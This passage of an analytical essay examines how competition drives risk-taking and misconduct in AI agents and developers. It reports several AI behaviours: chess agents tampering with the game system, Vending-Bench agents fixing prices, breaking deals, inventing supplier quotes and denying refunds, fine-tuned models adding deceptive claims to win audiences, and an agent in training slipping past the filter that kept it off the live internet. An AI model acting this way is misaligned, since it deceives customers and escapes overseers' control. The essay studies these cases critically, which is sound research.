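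No study published by late 2026 appears to compare payment by rank with payment by score in the same model and game while also assigning standing at random. A simple version would use the last round of a points game against a scripted rival. The model starts the round 10 points behind, level or 10 points ahead, and chooses one of three options. The plain option leaves its expected lead unchanged, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The wild option costs 2 points on average and raises the standard deviation to 10. The insured option also costs 2 points but lowers the standard deviation to 2.5. By the earlier formula Φ(d/s), the chances of winning are:

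| Standing | Plain | Wild | Insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 behind | 2.3% | 11.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Level | 50% | 42.1% | 21.2% |
| 10 ahead | 97.7% | 78.8% | 99.9% |

To maximize its average score, a model should always choose the plain option. To maximize its chance of winning, it should choose the wild option when behind, the plain one when level and the insured one when ahead. In half the trials, the model would be told that only its score counts, and in the other half that only winning counts. If it gambled when behind under both rules, it would be chasing losses rather than responding to the incentive. If it gambled whether behind, level or ahead when only winning counted, it would be taking risks because it was competing, even where those risks made winning less likely.

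Researchers could repeat each condition hundreds of times with fresh copies of the model, which a live market doesn't allow. They should also vary the wording and the order of the options, since Nof1 found that seemingly trivial differences in a prompt changed how its models traded. Li and Huang's poker tournament could serve as a harder version, because its 946 possible divisions of the chips make it easy to assign players' standings at random. The tournament would need a fixed last hand to give trailing players a reason to gamble.

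This experiment would still test only prompted models. To measure the effect of training, researchers could adapt the earlier test of whether risk-seeking carries over by training one copy of a model to score points in this game and another to win against the same rivals. Both copies would then play an unfamiliar game that rewards a high average score. If only the copy trained on wins chose variable options that lowered its expected score when it was behind, competitive training would have created a habit of gambling that persisted outside competition.

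## When competing to win leads to deception and rule-breaking

A losing competitor can take a bigger gamble within the rules, or it can break them. Breaking a rule is also a gamble if somebody might notice, because a competitor that is caught loses its place or more. The temptation to break the rules depends on what the competitor would have won by playing fairly.

### When cheating is worth the risk

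Suppose a prize is worth 1 to the winner and the losers get nothing. A competitor wins with probability w if it plays fairly, and with probability c if it cheats and nobody notices. The organiser catches cheats with probability q. A cheat who is caught can't win and also pays a penalty F, measured in prizes. Cheating is worthwhile if

(1 − q)c − qF > w,

which means that q must be less than (c − w)/(c + F).

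If disqualification is the only punishment, F is zero and the limit becomes 1 − w/c. A competitor with almost no chance of winning honestly then has a reason to cheat even if the organiser will probably catch it, because disqualification only takes away a prize it was unlikely to win.

The table applies this to the earlier formula Φ(d/s), with a spread of 10 points and a trick that adds 10 points to the final lead. The last two columns give the highest risk of being caught that is worth taking.

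| Expected lead if honest | Wins if honest | Wins if cheating unnoticed | Disqualification only | Disqualification and a fine equal to the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 behind | 2.3% | 15.9% | 86% | 12% |
| 10 behind | 15.9% | 50% | 68% | 23% |
| Level | 50% | 84.1% | 41% | 19% |
| 10 ahead | 84.1% | 97.7% | 14% | 7% |

Disqualification alone deters leaders but hardly deters competitors who are far behind. A losing competitor still has to pay a fine, however. With a fine, a competitor 20 points behind should accept less risk of being caught than one 10 points behind, because cheating would rarely let it win.

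Rewarding agents by score removes most of this difference. For example, an agent might score 100 honestly and 110 by cheating, but lose its whole score if caught. Cheating would then raise its expected score only if the chance of being caught were below about 9%, regardless of how its rivals score.

An agent learns only from the penalties it receives in training. If nothing in training detects a trick, q is zero, and training reinforces the trick whenever it helps at all, whether the agent is ahead or behind.

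### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to succeed in competition. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

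For each training item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked one. In one method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to reproduce only the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

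Each trained model then competed against its original version. The best results were 56.3% of sales, 54.9% of votes and 57.5% of choices on social media, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou report these as gains of 6.3%, 4.9% and 7.5%, alongside increases of 14.0% in deceptive marketing, 22.3% in election disinformation and 188.6% in disinformation on social media.

Some of these pairs combine a gain from one training run with misconduct from another. For example, the sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% misconduct figure came from Llama with text feedback. The next table pairs each gain with the misconduct from the same run.

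| Gain and run | Misconduct | Headline rise | Rise in that run | Flagged messages out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, 6.3 points (Llama, rejection) | Deceptive marketing | 14.0% | 5.7% | 23 to 25 |
| Votes, 4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation | 22.3% | 26.2% | 52 to 66 |
| | Populist rhetoric | 12.5% | 8.5% | 236 to 256 |
| Engagement, 7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation | 188.6% | 188.6% | 17 to 49 |
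| | Encouraging unsafe acts | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16 to 19 |

Most of the large percentages describe small numbers of messages. Only the jump from 17 to 49 is clearly too big to be due to chance. Each of the other increases is weak evidence on its own, but misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of five measures, two models and two methods. In the other two, disinformation in Llama's social-media posts fell while engagement rose.

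### What the judges rewarded and what the measures caught

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, flagged the misconduct by answering a fixed question about each message. For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained a number or quantitative claim missing from its source. A post that changed a death toll of "at least 78" to 80 therefore counted, but an invented claim without a number would not have. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which can make a speech more divisive without making it false. The researchers checked 20 examples per measure by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for every measure except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

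What the models learned to do depended on the simulated audience. The first audience was unusual because its members came from a collection of character biographies. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models' average gains were larger in five of six comparisons, but misconduct rose in only 13 of 20 cases. Populism and deceptive marketing still increased, while election disinformation didn't change on average.

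Real people also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training with text feedback to those it wrote before. They picked the later description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share the simulation predicted. The choices covered only 49 products, so the estimate is less certain than one might expect from 925 choices. The result also doesn't show that deception caused the preference, because only about one in forty of this model's pitches was flagged as deceptive.

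### Competition, or just a wish for approval?

In this training, the model's answer competed against another of its own answers. Neither was ahead or behind, and a message could not gain by damaging its opponent. Ordinary training from human feedback also relies on such comparisons, so the results may reflect optimising for approval more than competition. A model trained on the same audience's ratings of single messages might exaggerate just as much.

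Fine-tuning itself may cause some of the deception. In the sales task, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's deceptive pitches from about 9 to 15 out of 1,024, but raised its share of sales by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the model was using deception to compete, it barely helped. To test whether the deception comes from fine-tuning itself or from selecting winners, researchers could train one copy of the model on the winning messages, one on the highest-rated single messages and one on messages picked at random.

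The study does show what happens when q is zero. The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches when they chose. In one example, the trained model said a watch case was silicone, which the product description didn't mention. No shopper could discover the mistake, return the case or warn anyone else. A seller with repeat customers has more to lose from lying than one judged on a single pitch. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may be better informed and punish fabrication, which could reduce the effect.

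### Tampering with a lost game

The other evidence comes from models that researchers prompted to compete but didn't train on the outcome. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked language-model agents to beat a very strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some agents tampered with the game instead of relying on legal moves.

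This is the extreme case of the inequality. The chance of winning honestly was close to zero, so an agent that cared only about the result had almost nothing to lose by tampering, unless the penalty for it was worse than losing the game.

But tampering in a hopeless game doesn't prove that hopelessness caused it. A model might take an instruction to win as permission to use any available method, and tamper even against a weak opponent. Testing it against engines of different strengths, with the same computer access each time, would distinguish these explanations. If the inequality describes the model's behaviour, it should tamper less often as its chances of winning honestly improve.

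### Vending machines in competition

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the solo score is an average over five runs. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. AI Engineer notes that the Arena still scores each agent individually. So, as in the trading contests, the agents have a reason to maximise their own money, even though observers see a race.

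In July 2026 Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models used pseudonyms and began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street.

The best-known incident can be explained without risk-seeking. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 and that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, so a 1.6% rise in sales would make up for the cut. The others might retaliate, but a seller interested only in average profit could easily think the cut was worth that risk.

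TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. These counts are a poor measure of misconduct, because the truces were often price-fixing deals, and making such a deal is a more serious offence than breaking one, which can lower prices for customers. The article also reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but later proposed price floors or dividing up products. The model also invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

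TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi's prices. Without being told to, Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models, so a good result on standard audits didn't guarantee good behaviour in this market.

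Earlier tests give mixed evidence on whether misconduct pays:

- Claude Opus 4.6 joined a price cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported, and also made more money alone than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at just over $8,000 against just under $5,500.
- Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison.
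- Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels and no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour of the earlier kind, but also lower earnings.
- In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer.

Models differ in many ways besides honesty, so comparing their profits can't show how much profit came from lying. The counts of broken truces also don't show whether models misbehaved more when they were behind.

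Competition creates opportunities for some kinds of misconduct, such as price fixing, which requires a rival. But a business can lie to suppliers or ignore refunds without one. If a model lies more often per negotiation in the Arena than when it plays alone, competition is probably making it less honest. If the rates are the same, the profit goal or the model's general habits are a better explanation.

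### Threatening debaters with elimination

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debate factual questions, open research questions and social issues, both with and without competitive instructions. In the competitive version, the models were told that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform.

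Another language model scored the answers for "over-competition", which combines boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery. Accuracy here is the share of factual questions answered correctly. Factuality is the average rating, from 0 to 1, of an answer's claims when checked against web searches.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of elimination | Threat plus a fair judge |
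|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Social issues: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Social issues: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat roughly quadrupled over-competition on open-ended topics. It cut factuality by nearly two-thirds on research questions and by almost half on social issues. It had much less effect on questions with definite answers. This difference fits the inequality, because an exaggeration is harder to catch when there is no answer to check it against. The difference could also arise because essays leave more room for rhetoric.

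Adding a judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the boasting and attacks but also halved accuracy on the factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debate converge too early and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

Unlike *Moloch's Bargain*, the experiment has a control, the ordinary debate. But the prompt introduced a rival interest, a single winner and a threat of removal all at once, so we can't tell from the results which of them mattered. The models may also have recognised a familiar kind of story and acted it out. Most of what the researchers measured was bad manners, and the fall in factuality is more worrying.

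### Misconduct that did not pay

The experiments in *MemeEconomy* separate the threat of elimination from other pressures. In each round, an agent picks a meme and an online community to post it in, and earns karma based on how well the post does. Some memes are harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about real people. The agents know that offensive posts have a 30% chance of being removed and that they lose karma if this happens, but they don't know exactly how much each kind of post earns.

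A typical harmless, popular meme earns about 4,540 karma in the right community. A typical harmful one earns 5,100 if it stays up and loses 3,400 if moderators remove it, for an average of 2,550. The harmful meme therefore has a much lower average and very little extra upside. An agent a few hundred points behind in the last round might sensibly take that gamble, but over a whole tournament it is a bad bet even for an agent that cares only about first place.

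Ten agents competed while they could see a live leaderboard. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22% to 23% of rounds, took the first three places. The two volatile agents at the bottom of the standings, both versions of Google's Gemma 3, chose them in 88% and 92% of rounds. Mistral Large partly broke this pattern, coming fourth while choosing harmful memes half the time. But nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma if each of their harmful choices had earned the agent's own average for popular, harmless memes.

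The tournament probably didn't create the Gemma models' habit of choosing harmful memes. They had already done so in 72% and 79% of rounds when playing alone and without pressure, and they seldom mentioned any harm in their reasoning. They may have been bad at judging memes rather than willing to cause harm to win.

Agents chose harmful memes about as often when their karma was above the median (37.2% of the time) as when it was below (37.8%). The inequality predicts more misconduct from competitors who are behind, at least when disqualification is the main penalty. In this experiment, agents lost karma for a removed post whatever their standing, and standing wasn't randomly assigned, so the result is only moderate evidence against an effect of standing.

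*MemeEconomy* also reports that punishment failed to deter agents, because they chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and only 34.5% after a round without one. But moderators remove more posts from agents that post harmful memes more often. Suppose one agent chooses harmful memes in 20% of rounds and another in 90%, and neither reacts to punishment. If moderators removed 30% of harmful memes, the two agents together would choose harmful memes 77% of the time after a removal and 51% of the time otherwise. A gap like the reported one can therefore appear even if removals don't change any agent's behavior.

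Raising the stated risk of removal is a cleaner test of deterrence. When the researchers raised it from 30% to 50%, the rate of harmful choices rose from 30% to 36% without pressure and from 40% to 43% with it. Both increases could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the agents weighed the risk of getting caught as the inequality assumes.

In a test of three models on the same 33 events, adding a rule that eliminated agents who failed to reach a karma target raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even in calm language. Telling the models to pursue karma aggressively didn't increase harmful choices on average, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. The elimination rule resembles the survival threat in the debates more than a prize for first place, because an agent could reach its target without beating anyone.

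The models didn't need harmful memes to survive. One version of the high-pressure prompt set a target of 1,365 karma per round, less than a third of what a typical popular, harmless meme could earn in the right community. Self-preservation also doesn't fully explain the harmful choices, which rose by another nine percentage points on average when each model advised a client under the same pressure instead of playing for itself.

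## How competition between AI developers affects the risks they accept

The race between AI developers can itself be close to winner-take-all if the first to build a much more capable system gains far more than the second. Besides gaming leaderboards, a developer can try to get ahead by spending less time on safety. Theorists have modelled that choice, and experimenters have studied it in games played by people and by language models.

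### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. More safety means slower progress, so each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

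A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, and μ sets how much skill can add, so cutting corners usually decides the race if μ is small, and skill usually decides it if μ is large.

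Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins 1/n of the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra wins are worth se each. But the team also loses ε in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

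s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and only its lead over the second team, Δ, matters. If the leader sets its safety at s, the second team would have to set its own at s − Δ to overtake. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) for letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1) therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

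When AI developers compete, caution shrinks the leader's lead, so the leader becomes reckless when a rival is close. This differs from the earlier rule for a win-or-lose reward, under which caution protects a lead.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions.

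### More teams and more information

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capability range (μ), enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1, 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3, 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3, 1 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 5, 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5, 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

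Risk falls when skill matters more and when teams dislike each other less. These directions are more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the real values of μ or e.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, with one exception in the table. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

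Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close, has less reason to cut corners. Knowing only their own capability is safer than knowing everyone's in some cases and riskier in others. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.2, the risk is 89% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

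The teams would often do better by agreeing to be careful. With five teams and μ and e both at 1, uninformed teams choose a safety level of 0.2. Each team wins a fifth of the time and avoids disaster in a fifth of those wins, for an expected value of 0.04. If all chose full safety, each would expect 0.2. But a team that then secretly lowered its safety by 0.01 would gain about 0.01 from extra wins and lose 0.002 from extra disasters, so the agreement wouldn't hold without enforcement.

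### Laggards and riskier research

A developer can also take risks without neglecting safety, by betting on an unproven research method. The economist Luís Cabral modeled this choice in 2003 as a long race between two firms, each choosing a steady or a variable way of advancing. He found conditions under which the leader chooses the steady way and the trailing firm chooses the variable one. Axel Anderson and Cabral extended the result in 2007. In their model, the firms' choices affect how much the gap between them varies but not its average change. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind. Under one further condition, both firms gamble while neither is far ahead, and a clear leader soon emerges.

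These gambles seek variance, as in the earlier examples, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* accept a higher chance of disaster to move faster. The two kinds of risk can come from different competitors. In Cabral's race the laggard takes the risk, but in the Armstrong model with full information, the leader's risk is the one that matters.

A failed research project mostly harms the firm that tried it, and outsiders may even benefit when competing firms try two methods instead of one. A dangerous AI system, however, can harm people who had no part in the race between developers.

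Suppose a company can skip a test to raise its chance of winning a $100 billion prize by one percentage point. Skipping it also adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. The company's expected gain is $1 billion and its expected loss is $50 million, so it skips the test, even though the expected loss to everyone else is $5 billion. Making the company pay for all the harm would only partly fix this, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

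The Armstrong model doesn't include people outside the race. A disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, so the teams take account of their own share of the harm, but they still race. Adding harm to outsiders would make the outcome worse for society without changing what the teams do.

### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to act for a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. After round 5, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

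An Unsafe choice also earned a player 1.4 units more than a Safe one in the same round, whatever the rival did. But it risked a setback, which could happen only to a player who won or tied and wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which was fixed for each pair.

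These are a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |
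| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player who makes a single Unsafe move against a careful rival wins the whole prize at little risk, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both players always choose Unsafe at that maximum, each would be better off losing narrowly, because losers face no setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population whose members copy strategies that earn more. It qualifies the Armstrong model, in which teams choose their safety once and can't respond to each other. In the population model, a player can start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. When the maximum risk is 90%, this strategy is the only equilibrium among the four in the model. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, the model's main setting predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of maximum risk, from lowest to highest.

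People showed no such collapse, choosing Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time from the second round on. To fit these figures, the researchers had to make copying much less sensitive to earnings, so that a player had only a 62% chance of adopting a strategy that earned 50 units more.

### What went with unsafe choices

Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race. The payoffs may help explain the first failure. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe move adds 10 percentage points to the setback risk under the higher maximum and 6.7 under the lower, a small difference next to the prize.

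The researchers added the 10% condition later. Players chose Unsafe more often in it, but 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two conditions. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other factors.

The best-known findings come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient ranged from 0.607 to 0.863 across specifications, which corresponds to a 65% to 70% chance of choosing Unsafe for a player who would otherwise choose it half the time. Another regression gave each pair its own baseline, and its coefficient was 0.282, just short of statistical significance. Some of the association may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

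The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the two simpler regressions, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, with coefficients of 0.106 and 0.065 per step. In the most detailed one, the coefficient was −0.296, which means less Unsafe play by leaders, but it applies only if both players had just chosen Safe. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of a one-step lead in each situation:

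| Choices in the previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player Unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

Even the −0.296 was only just significant, and it shrank to −0.238 and lost significance when the regression left out the player's first move.

Two features of the game make it hard to tell how being ahead or behind affects a player's choices. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer them tend to be ahead, which can hide any caution that a lead produces. A player who has given up on winning should also choose Unsafe in every round, because it pays 1.4 units more and losers can't suffer a setback. Trailing players who choose Unsafe more often may therefore be collecting the extra units rather than trying to catch up.

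Every participant had a rival and the same prize. Without a comparison group that played alone or for a shared prize, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Each setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment also can't show whether people would be as willing to endanger others.

### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* put language models into the same game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices varied enormously:

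| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model can have an average close to the human one and still play differently from a person. Individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow band. The models also responded to different things. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while GPT-5-nano barely reacted to the risk level.

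The researchers then ran races with three to five players and gave some models a persona, a sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. For GPT-5-nano, the effect of position changed direction with the persona:

| Persona | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 33.1% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 32.8% |
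| Risk-seeking | 63.2% | 50.2% |

The reversal probably comes from selection. Suppose half the agents choose Unsafe 80% of the time and the other half 40%, regardless of their position. The first group moves faster and usually leads. If it makes up three-quarters of the leaders and a quarter of the agents in last place, leaders will choose Unsafe 70% of the time and agents in last place 50%. Neither this study nor the one with people assigned positions at random, which would have ruled this out.

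Personas had a much larger effect than position. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe close to 0% of the time with a cautious persona and close to 100% with a risk-seeking one, whether it was leading or last. A company that let such a model make decisions could change how much risk the model takes by giving it a one-sentence persona.

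It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions about the race. It answered 97% of the questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of those about the current state of the race, 22% about the next state and 17% about expected earnings. This model was not among the seven in the comparison, and larger models may do better. Still, the result suggests that a model can make sensible-looking moves without tracking the race correctly.

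### Safety rules that depend on rivals

At least one AI developer has safety rules that depend partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets out its safeguards against severe harm, commits the company not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report on the framework, quotes a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it wouldn't do this lightly and would keep its protections at "a level more protective".

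In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the 2025 wording may change.

The provision resembles the strategy of starting Safe and then copying the rival, except that the developer doesn't fully match the rival. If several developers adopted it, the others could relax their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one and still keep their promises.

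Such a rule could also have a reason other than competition. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected system, refusing them the same help prevents less harm than it otherwise would. This argument applies to misuse, where one system can replace another, but not to a system that might escape its developer's control, because a second unsafe system adds its own risk to the first. A provision that covered both dangers would therefore be harder to justify on public-interest grounds than one limited to misuse.

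A rule is also weak evidence of what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, and the median score was about 18%. It found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions from them, or even to tell afterwards whether the company had kept them. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

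### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence that a developer may halt work over a safety risk despite competition. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

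OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the training pause from September 20 to October 1. The full halt may have been shorter than those 11 days, because Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites.

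This was OpenAI's second slowdown in a few months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company planned to release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that this came days after Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI therefore didn't simply match its closest rival, the way players in the race game tended to.

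The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while without waiting for its competitors, but not that it would accept a long delay. Suppose a company expects to finish three months ahead of its rival, with a standard deviation of three months. It has an 84% chance of finishing first by the earlier formula, Φ(d/s). An 11-day pause lowers that to 81%, while a six-month pause lowers it to 16%. A company that cared mostly about winning could accept the short pause for even a small expected benefit.

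Several motives could explain OpenAI's decision. It may have feared for the public, or feared another breach that would damage its reputation and invite regulation. Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both heading for stock market listings, which could be a reason to hurry or to avoid a scandal. OpenAI's statements don't show which motive it had. It has said it will push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, but a company would want its rivals bound by such rules whether it cared about safety or about its lead.

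The competitor provision is just as ambiguous. OpenAI could have written it out of fear of losing, or because it thought safeguards would do less good once a rival had abandoned them. A decision would be stronger evidence of motive if it greatly hurt the company's business and mainly protected other people. The September pause fits that description poorly, because it was short and the incidents also threatened OpenAI.

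OpenAI's new monitoring may better indicate how much of its competitive position the company would give up, since the monitoring uses about 20% more computing power for as long as it runs. It too protects the company as well as the public.

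## Reducing unwanted risk-taking before and after deployment

Variable results are useful when an agent can try many times, failures do little harm, and somebody can pick out the best result. For example, in the search for a proof or a faster chip program, a checker discards the failures. Variability is harmful when every action takes effect, when other people bear the losses, or when many copies of an agent fail together. A patient who gets a dangerous answer from a medical assistant isn't helped by another patient getting an excellent one.

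### One contest and a thousand deployments

Suppose a developer compares three policies in a contest against nine rivals who always score 10.

| Policy | Result of one use | Chance of winning the contest | Average total over 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Coin-flip | 18 or 0 at even odds | 50% | 9,000 |
| Fragile | 12 nine times in ten, otherwise −200 | 90% | −9,200 |

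The fragile policy wins the contest most often but is by far the worst one to deploy. In a contest, losing by 210 points counts the same as losing by one. Over 1,000 uses, the fragile policy fails about 100 times, and each failure wipes out the gains from nearly 17 successes. A short test could easily miss this, because five trial runs contain no failure 59% of the time.

When an agent is used repeatedly, the best policy is the one with the highest average result, even if that policy gambles, provided that the failures are tolerable and don't all happen at once.

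### Rewarding the margin as well as the win

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding only first place. If the reward rises linearly with the score, training favours the steady policy in the table. But an agent trained this way may give up wins it could have had, or hardly compete at all.

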